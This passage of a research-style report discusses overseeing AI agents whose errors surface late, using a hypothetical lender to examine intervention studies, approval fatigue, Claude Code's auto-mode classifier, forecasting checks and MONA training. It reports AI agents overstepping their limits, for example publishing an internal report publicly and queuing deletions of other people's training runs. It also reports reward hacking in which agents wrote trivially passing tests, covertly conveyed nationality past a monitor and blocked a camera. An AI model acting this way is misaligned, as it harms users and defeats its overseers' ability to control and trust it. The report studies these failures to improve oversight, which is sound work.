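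An AI supervisor followed each run and saw every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment and declaration that the task was complete before it took effect. That came to about 17 checkpoints per run. As described earlier, it could replace one action and didn't know how the run would end. Suppose it replaced the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ with $a'$. The software restored the state before step $t$, carried out $a'$ and let the agent continue on its own, five times over. It did the same with the original action $a_t$ as a placebo. If $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the effect of the intervention is

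$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t).$$

The placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a supervisor would get credit for these successes.

The net score is the average effect over all 87 runs, minus 5 points for each run in which the supervisor intervened:

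| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Effect on failing runs | Good runs with an intervention | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

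The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and in few of the good ones, so they could evidently detect trouble. But their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points, because choosing when to intervene and which action to substitute was harder than noticing a problem. The two best supervisors performed too similarly to rank, and one of them is a small model that anyone can download.

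Canale and Soulis also showed four of these models the complete failed runs, told them that the runs had failed, and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2, which is 14.5 points more than it scored live on the same runs. For the other three models, the difference between the two tests could be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. A lender that chose a supervisor by how well it explains past failures could therefore choose one that is worse at correcting live runs.

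The study covers one simulated back office, and its agents made mistakes but did not try to deceive the supervisor. Failing runs made up 71% of the total, far more than they would in practice. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, and the supervisor intervened in 12% of the good ones, as GPT-6.1 Sol did. It would interrupt about 119 good runs to reach the 10 bad ones. In the simulation, interrupting good runs did no damage because the agents still finished their tasks.

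The study's main limit when applied to late results is that the program could check every run as soon as it ended. A wrong refund was already wrong on the day it was issued, and the supervisor could have found the error using documents in the system. Supervisors never had to predict how people would behave months later.

The gains have been smaller in other settings. *OSGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail on an agent that operated a computer in situations with hidden risks. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped one that had previously succeeded.

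### What people do at checkpoints

Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls classed only 0.8% of them as irreversible and found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because people stop approving each step as they gain experience, and instead step in when something goes wrong. That works when the user can see the problem, such as a program failing its tests, but interrupting an agent can't undo an action like mailing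 letters after it has happened.

Anthropic couldn't inspect the data behind Claude's classifications because of privacy rules. The calls come from one company's customers, and nearly half the calls concern software. Anthropic also couldn't see whether customers had someone check the agent's work afterwards. A person "in the loop" may approve every request without reading it.

This last problem is *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is so used to approving that they let a dangerous one through. The paper treats attention as limited, so every unnecessary question leaves less for the others. Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 incident reports mentioned earlier, the user had let the agent approve its own actions.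 The Singapore Consensus adds that attackers could cause such fatigue on purpose.

To test how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

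These results probably understate what a careful reviewer can do, since the testers worked on someone else's code in a test environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that caught 89% of the same commands.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions, but most of those requests are harmless, so the high rate does not itself show carelessness. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a system that learns a user's preferences from them may infer the wrong preferences.

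### Leaving approval to a classifier

Anthropic released a preview of its automatic reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records the general release in July. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, run without review. For other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking. If the decision is to block, the model reviews the action again and reasons at length. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

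The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Blocked although harmless | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Let through | 6.6% | 17% |
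| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

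Reviewing actions appears to be much harder when the instructions are ambiguous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with deliberately vague requests to tidy up branches, cancel jobs and restart services. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The exact figures are uncertain because this is a second-hand account and an AI model did much of the labelling. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar but milder finding from a benchmark called AmPermBench, which may be the same test.

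Some consequential choices don't look dangerous. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. They gave eight models the session record up to that point and asked which decision the user should check. The best scores were only about 0.5 out of 1, even when software had organised the record for the model. In one of their examples, an agent drops incomplete data records, which changes the population an analysis describes. A lender's agent could do the same while preparing a new approval rule, and no list of dangerous commands would include that step.

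### When review pays

Nobody can review every action carefully, so the lender has to decide which actions are worth the cost of review. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is harmful and $L$ the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. The reviewer stops a harmful action with probability $d$ and a harmless one with probability $f$. Each review costs $c$, and each wrongful stop costs $D$.

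Without review, the expected loss is $pL$. With review, it is

$$c+p(1-d)L+(1-p)fD.$$

Review pays if this is less than $pL$, which means

$$p\,d\,L>c+(1-p)\,f\,D.$$

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average, assuming that stopping a harmful action causes no loss beyond that of the review itself.

Suppose the lender's agent wants to delete a batch of records. There is a 0.5% chance that the batch includes files the lender will need, which would cost it 200,000 dollars in lost disputes. A review costs 40 dollars. The reviewer wrongly stops 5% of harmless deletions, and each such delay costs 500 dollars. The review then pays if

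$$0.005\times 200{,}000\times d>40+0.995\times 0.05\times 500,$$

or $1{,}000\,d>65$. A reviewer who catches more than 6.5% of bad deletions is worth having. Anthropic's testers, at 13.6%, would qualify. After 50 requests, at 5%, they no longer would.

Fatigue therefore adds a cost that $c$ leaves out. Suppose a reviewer who gets only five deletion batches a day catches 17% of the bad ones, preventing an average loss of 850 dollars. If the lender also sends the reviewer 95 routine requests a day, and the reviewer then catches only 5% of the bad batches, the prevented loss falls to 250 dollars. To be worthwhile, the 95 extra reviews would have to prevent other losses of more than 600 dollars plus their own cost.

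Reviewing a single letter before an agent sends it isn't worth anyone's time. If one letter in 1,000 contains an error that costs 100 dollars to fix, even a perfect reviewer saves only 10 cents per letter on average. But if the agent uses one template for 10,000 customers, the same error costs a million dollars, and a perfect review of the template saves 1,000 dollars, also on average.

Automatic review is cheap enough to be worthwhile even when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a check costs one cent and a wrongful stop costs one dollar. At auto mode's published rates ($d$ of 83% and $f$ of 0.4%), reviewing an action that could cause a loss of 1,000 dollars saves money on average if more than about 1 in 59,000 such actions is harmful. The lender could have a classifier check every action and have staff review only the few where a mistake would be expensive and permanent.

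### When the reviewer would have to see the future

The formula needs a value for $d$. Anthropic could measure it because everyone agrees the planted commands were dangerous. Canale and Soulis could measure the effect of an intervention because a program checked the result immediately. For a new loan approval rule, nobody knows at the time of the review whether the rule is harmful.

Even after waiting 24 months, a lender can't tell what share of the bad rules its reviewer caught. Suppose a credit manager refuses 20 of 100 proposed rules, and 8 of the 80 approved ones turn out to be bad. If all 20 refused rules were also bad, the manager caught 20 of 28 bad rules, or 71%. If none of the refused rules were bad, the manager caught 0%. The true share could be anywhere in that range because the lender never used the refused rules, so the selective labels problem applies to the reviewer too.

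The uncertainty affects whether the review is worth doing. A bad rule like the one with payment-free months leads to 840 extra defaults over two years, which cost the lender about 2.5 million dollars at 3,000 dollars each. Suppose 10% of proposed rules are this bad, a review costs 5,000 dollars, and the manager wrongly refuses 20% of good rules, each of which would have earned the lender 500,000 dollars. The review is then worth its cost only if $d$ is above 38%. If $d$ is 80%, each review saves the lender about 107,000 dollars on average. If $d$ is 20%, each review loses the lender about 45,000 dollars on average. The manager is then just as likely to refuse a good rule as a bad one, so an approved rule still has a 10% chance of being bad, the same as before the review.

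Better simulation may not help, since the studies above measured foresight over only a few actions. To predict defaults, a world model would have to predict how a new group of borrowers will behave under future economic conditions. The lender would have the same difficulty finding out whether those predictions were any good.

A reviewer can recognise many irreversible errors without foreseeing their consequences. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent set out to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training runs. Auto mode stopped both, and blocking the publication did not require predicting who might read the report. Similarly, a reviewer who knew that the volume deleted at PocketOS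 held both the production database and its latest backups would have had good reason to refuse the deletion.

The same applies to some harms that appear late. The reviewer can't know which former customer will dispute a debt in four years, but they can find out today whether another copy of the old records exists and whether such disputes happen. Most of auto mode's known misses were also errors about the present, because the classifier detected the danger but misjudged consent.

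This reply is strong for actions that destroy or disclose something, at least when the reviewer can see what is at stake. It is weaker for approval rules, whose harm depends on how thousands of people respond, but a reviewer can still catch some problems when a rule is proposed. The credit manager may not know how many borrowers would default on a loan with three payment-free months, but can see from the terms alone that the lender's check at month five would miss them. The manager can then refuse the rule until the lender has a better check.

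## Testing advice and forecasts that cannot yet be scored

Flaws in a long-range strategy are usually harder to see than flaws in the terms of a loan. Suppose the lender asks an AI whether to close its branches and lend only through an app, and the AI recommends doing so because profits should be higher in ten years. (All figures about the lender in this section are invented.) Nobody can score this advice before 2036, and even then nobody will know what the lender would have earned with its branches open.

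### Splitting the advice into forecasts

Advice of this kind depends on forecasts, some of which *resolve* (the answer becomes known) early. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, reports that an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The AI said this would require a treatment that works against more than 200 viruses. The treatment would have to pass trials and win approval, and people would have to use it for a mild illness. Nobody can score the 7% until 2040, but the trials should produce results years earlier.

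The lender can ask its AI for a similar list, on the assumption that it closes the branches:

| Forecast | Probability | Resolves after |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the branch customers install the app | 80% | 3 months |
| Fewer than 5% of app borrowers are 60 days late at month five | 70% | 5 months |
| Fewer than 6% of these borrowers default | 65% | 24 months |
| Profit in 2036 is higher than it would have been with branches | 60% | Never |

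A list like this already exposes some overconfidence. If a plan needs five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has only a 33% chance of success. But good early results are weak evidence about later ones, since customers who install the app in 2026 may still leave for a competitor in 2030.

*Save 2050* (2026) proposes scoring distant forecasts in stages, much as futures exchanges settle gains and losses daily. The interim score would come from surrogates and from what later forecasters believe. Scoring against later forecasters' beliefs rewards a forecaster for anticipating later opinion, which is useful only if later opinion is closer to the truth.

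The forecast about profit in 2036 never resolves because it compares the plan with a counterfactual. Asking for two conditional forecasts, one with closures and one without, doesn't solve this. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of COVID-19 mask mandates. A forecaster who thinks mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, an AI might predict low profits after branch closures because struggling lenders tend to close branches. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same.

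According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using the strategy game Freeciv to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can directly observe what would have happened under different conditions.

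### Do the forecasts fit together?

The lender can check the AI's forecasts for contradictions before any of them resolve. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that defaults stay below 6% and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that they don't. The two probabilities should sum to 100% but sum to 120%.

If the AI bet at its own odds, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if defaults stay below 6%, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if they don't. The two tickets cost \$1.20 together and exactly one wins, so the AI loses 20 cents whatever happens. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, though the lender doesn't know which.

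In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checking AI systems for contradictions when people can't grade their decisions. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record.

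Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency also indicates accuracy. They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, if the odds shift as the trader bets. For a forecast $p$ of an event and $q$ of its opposite, the profit is

$$V(p,q)=-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

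Forecasts of 70% for an event and 50% for its opposite score about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01 or more, which corresponds to forecasts of 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are as far from summing to 100% as 50% and 60% are, but they score 0.057 because errors near 0% and 100% are more serious.

One of the ten checks used requires that the probability of $A$, times the probability of $B$ given $A$, equal the probability of both. If the lender's AI gives a 30% chance of a recession and a 60% chance of heavy losses in a recession, it must give an 18% chance of both.

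The researchers put about 5,000 sets of related questions to most of their forecasters, which they built from eight language models. The underlying questions had already resolved, but only after the models' training data ended. This allowed the researchers to compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its *Brier score*, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The correlations were:

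| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| $P(A\text{ or }B)$ within its possible range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The check on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, but the simple check from the betting example correlated negatively with accuracy errors on one of them. Part of the correlation probably arises because better models tend to be better at most tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

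Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Their method replaces its forecasts with the odds at which the trader would stop betting, which turns 70% and 50% into about 60% and 40%. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. A useless forecaster that answers 50% to everything would still pass several of the checks perfectly. Consistency is therefore a better test when developers haven't trained the AI to be consistent.

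Simple contradictions have also become rarer. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed a check comparing its forecasts for an event and its opposite more than half the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, though they sometimes misapply probability. Harder checks may still separate good forecasters from bad ones. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can then test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

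### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Coherent forecasts can still be careless, and a forecaster who will never be scored has little reason to work hard. Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, which pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If the other group is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same research.

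The method works only with certain groups of forecasters. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all win by answering 0 without any effort. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, they have to do it too. The lender would therefore need forecasters who have good track records and can't communicate with the other group.

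Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Someone who finds an important article in a rare language loses money by using it if the other group missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

In their experiment, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India, a little under four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

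| What earned a \$100 prize | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the actual result | 423 | −0.53 |
| Being close to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 |

Lower numbers are better, and 0 is the average error in the group with the random draw. *Superforecasters* are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Predicting their answers worked about as well as predicting the result itself. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse.

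Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later studies partly supported the ranking. Like the forecasters, they found restrictions on large gatherings relatively ineffective, but the evidence for stay-at-home orders was weaker than the forecasters expected.

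Agreement doesn't help if both groups make the same mistake. Suppose 24 forecasters predict the lender's default rate, each with a random error of about 2 percentage points. They all also guess 3 points too low, because they learned from years without a recession. If $b$ is the shared error, $\sigma$ the size of the random errors and $n$ the number of forecasters, the mean squared error of their average is

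$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=9+\frac{4}{24}\approx 9.2,$$

so the average is typically off by about 3 points. If the lender splits them into two groups of 12, the groups' averages will typically differ by less than 1 point. The lender would see two independent groups agree and have no sign that both were wrong.

Something like this may have happened in the COVID-19 study. In August 2020, the forecasters' median estimate was 280,000 American deaths for that year, but just under 379,000 people died. They had given a number that high about a one-in-four chance, so the miss could be bad luck. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasts about AI may be another case, since Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

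Shared errors are more likely when the forecasters are AIs. Copies of one model have the same training, so rewarding one copy for predicting another's answers mostly measures how similar they are. Using models from different companies helps, but they still learn from much of the same text. The lender could ask the AI to predict what a panel of experienced credit managers would say, which would add another source of knowledge but also the managers' errors.

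### Testing on questions from the past

Another way to avoid the wait is *backtesting*, in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before them. The lender could give the AI everything it knew in 2016 and ask whether it should have closed its branches then. The test is fair only if the AI knows nothing from after 2016.

The choice of test questions can leak later knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester uses the question in 2025 because its answer is known, the answer has to be no, since it could be known by then only if she had died. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set, and at least 10% in another, gave away the answer by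 resolving early.

The lender could easily make this mistake. If it tests the AI on 24-month loans from a year ago and includes only those with a final result, every loan in the test has either defaulted or been repaid early. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if testers could have confirmed its answer by now, whatever that answer was. For the lender, this means using only loans at least 24 months old.

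Search engines are another source of leaks. Web pages change while their dates stay the same, and the search engine was trained on later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021. A saved collection of old documents prevents leaks from changed pages, but preventing leaks from the search engine requires a search method that wasn't trained on later data.

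The AI may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date does not guarantee the model has no later information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to forget later events does not reproduce real ignorance of them.

A model's release date is a safer limit, since its training must have ended by then, but it leaves only a short period of later events to test on. By October 2026, a model released in January 2026 can be tested on at most nine months of events it has not seen. To test ten-year forecasts this way, the lender would need a model from 2016, when language models could do very little. Someone could instead train a modern model only on text from before 2016, if they could keep all later text out.

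Even without leaks, a backtest covers only one version of history. Suppose 100 questions all depend on who wins an election, and both candidates have an even chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with certainty, scoring either 0, which is perfect, or 1. The gambler does worse on average, but if ten gamblers pick at random, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score and top the ranking. Similarly, a lender that chooses the AI with the best results from a few good years could end up with one that simply assumed there would be no recession. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates.

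### Letting two AIs argue

Unlike these tests, *debate* examines the reasons for the advice. Two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or another model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

Debate suits long plans because an opponent can find the weak point that the judge would miss. Suppose the plan to close the branches contains 200 claims, one of which is badly wrong. A manager who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. An opposing AI can read all 200 and attack the worst, so the manager has to examine only that one. For example, the opponent may point out that the plan counts savings on rent from 2027, although the leases run until 2031. The manager can then check the leases.

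But most of what matters about the plan isn't in any document. The AI that defends the plan may put the chance of a recession by 2031 at 20%, while its opponent puts it at 50%. The manager can check whether they counted past recessions correctly and whether their conclusions follow, but the documents don't show which estimate is better, and both models may be arguing honestly. A manager who can't tell may side with whichever model argues better. If both models make the same mistake about the economy, neither will point it out.

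The manager can learn more from such a dispute by finding a question that will be settled soon and on which the two models disagree. Suppose the defender gives an 80% chance that half the branch customers install the app within three months, and the opponent gives 40%. If half do install it, this doubles the odds that the defender understands these customers better than the opponent does, and if not, those odds fall to a third of what they were. The result reveals little about 2031, but it is evidence that doesn't depend on which model argued better.

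AI forecasting companies already use a form of debate between models. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some of the best systems combine language models from several companies, and that these models research parts of a question and debate the answer. The systems do well in tournaments, but the results don't show how much the debates contribute.

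### How far ahead the track records reach

AI forecasters have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time.

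The comparison on ForecastBench has weaknesses. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Many questions also come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that no entrant clearly beat the price it received with the question, and neither did the superforecasters' median forecast.

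For the lender, the main problem is that the questions resolve so soon. The leading system's entry has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, so its results in July probably covered about two months. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data. Good Judgment has an interest in saying this because it sells human forecasts, but the dates support its point.

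Few results exist for different forecast horizons, and those cover very short ones. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored AI predictions of economic statistics up to seven days before their release. Even within that week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below a simple statistical method at the one-day horizon, while GPT-5's results hardly changed.

Human forecasts have been scored over longer periods. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, almost three years later, and found the two groups about equally accurate. Astral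 Codex Ten mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts by people.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether skill at forecasting over months carries over to decades, especially for vague concepts whose definitions people can dispute. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks, but say the gains may be limited to the next one to five years.

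Waiting may not provide the missing evidence about an AI system, because its live track record can't be longer than the system has existed. By the time the lender can judge a 2026 model's ten-year forecasts, it will probably have replaced that model several times. The lender can save each model's forecasts and put the same questions to later models, but a good score for the old model would be only indirect evidence about the new one.

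## Training agents without waiting for outcomes

A developer who wants to train an AI to give good ten-year advice faces the same wait as the lender that wants to score it. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. If the reward is profit after ten years, an agent that gives advice in 2026 has no reward to learn from until 2036.

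Even with a delay of 24 months, the lender's agent has few outcomes to learn from, because it completes only two trajectories a year. (All figures about the lender in this section are invented.) In its basic form, reinforcement learning credits each of the forty or so steps in a trajectory with the trajectory's single result. Suppose the agent's habit of dropping incomplete records costs 100,000 dollars per rule, while everything else, from the economy to the other steps, makes profits vary with a standard deviation of 500,000 dollars. To have an 80% chance of detecting the habit's effect from results alone, the lender would need about 785 trajectories, half of them without the habit. Collecting them would take almost 400 years.

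Training also rewards whatever the measurement catches, so an agent that trains on early arrears would learn tricks like the payment-free months.

### Judging steps instead of results

Developers can train an AI on judgements of its individual steps (*process supervision*) instead of on final results (*outcome supervision*). A supervisor can judge the steps before the result exists. In an essay from Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for process supervision and propose breaking a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, then collecting human demonstrations and feedback for each piece. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, an AI could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People can grade these steps today, even if the supplements take years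 to show an effect.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect outcome supervision to improve AI fastest where results come quickly, so AI would become much better at persuading people in short conversations than at predicting the effects of a policy over thirty years. They also expect a capable AI trained on a measured outcome to eventually raise the measurement by whatever means is easiest, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Training without an outcome measure gives the AI no such measurement to game.

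They concede that training a whole system on its final result can almost always improve any one metric. Once developers do this, the parts lose their separate meaning and it becomes hard to go back. In the comments, one reader doubted that anyone would resist the pressure to train on the final metric. Another thought a complicated system of understandable parts might be no easier to predict than one trained for a known outcome, so supervisors might do better to spend their time specifying the outcome.

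A more basic objection is that supervisors can reward only what they recognise as good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Process supervision by those players would have discouraged it. Similarly, a credit manager who wrongly believes that seasonal workers don't repay loans would train the agent to refuse them.

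How much this objection matters depends on how good the outcome measure is. A strange move in Go is good if it wins, but a strange lending rule with few early arrears may be very good or may just be hiding them. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a compromise for business advice, in which the AI learns from choices that people judged good beforehand and uses predicted long-term results only to pick among options that look about equally good.

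### How MONA separates foresight from results

Judging every step doesn't help enough if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. An agent can then learn to set up a trick with one step and exploit it with another, as long as each step looks acceptable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose to stop this with "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The training works as follows:

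1. The agent takes one action, for example removing the requirement for proof of income.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, estimates how much this action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to this estimate and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes its next action and gets a new score, none of which flows back to the previous action.

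Both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ that maximises the sum of two terms:

| | Immediate reward | Value of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | $r(s_t,a_t)$ | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$ |
| **MONA** | $r^I(s_t,a_t)$ | $r^A(s_t,a_t)$ |

The upper right term is the sum of the agent's future rewards, where the factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. MONA replaces this sum with the overseer's approval $r^A$.

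Suppose the lender's agent could first change how the lender counts late payments, then offer loans whose late payments the new count misses. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also reward the change to the count, because it leads to a good final score. MONA rewards that change only if the overseer sees a good reason for it, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training, and an agent might carry out such a trick for other reasons.

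### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that almost any program passes | Write better programs, with lower scores on the agent's own tests |
| Decide on loans without using nationality | Pass on nationality in disguise | Ignore nationality |
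| Push one box into a hole on a small grid | Block the camera with one box, then push in both | Push in one box |

In the loan task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, so an agent could score higher by hinting at nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor noticing.

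The agent with ordinary training cheated by conveying nationality through its tone, and received almost no penalties from the monitor. One applicant earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. The agent's summary described her debts as very low relative to her income when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little money left over when the researchers changed her nationality to English. Changing only the nationality on applications greatly reduced this agent's score but didn't affect the score of the MONA agent, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

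*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures for the box task, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it blocked the camera in 0% of runs and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

These tests show that MONA can prevent tricks that span several steps, but none of them involved late results. In the loan task, a program could immediately check the agent's decision against the right one and reward it. A real lender couldn't give that reward for 24 months, so the overseer would have to estimate the value of the final decision as well.

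### What MONA costs

An agent that trains with MONA has little chance of learning something like Move 37, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. It can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is exactly the total future reward if an expert with policy $\pi$ took over afterwards. Adding the immediate reward gives the action's full value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q_\pi(s,a)$, and since the expert's own choice is among the candidates,

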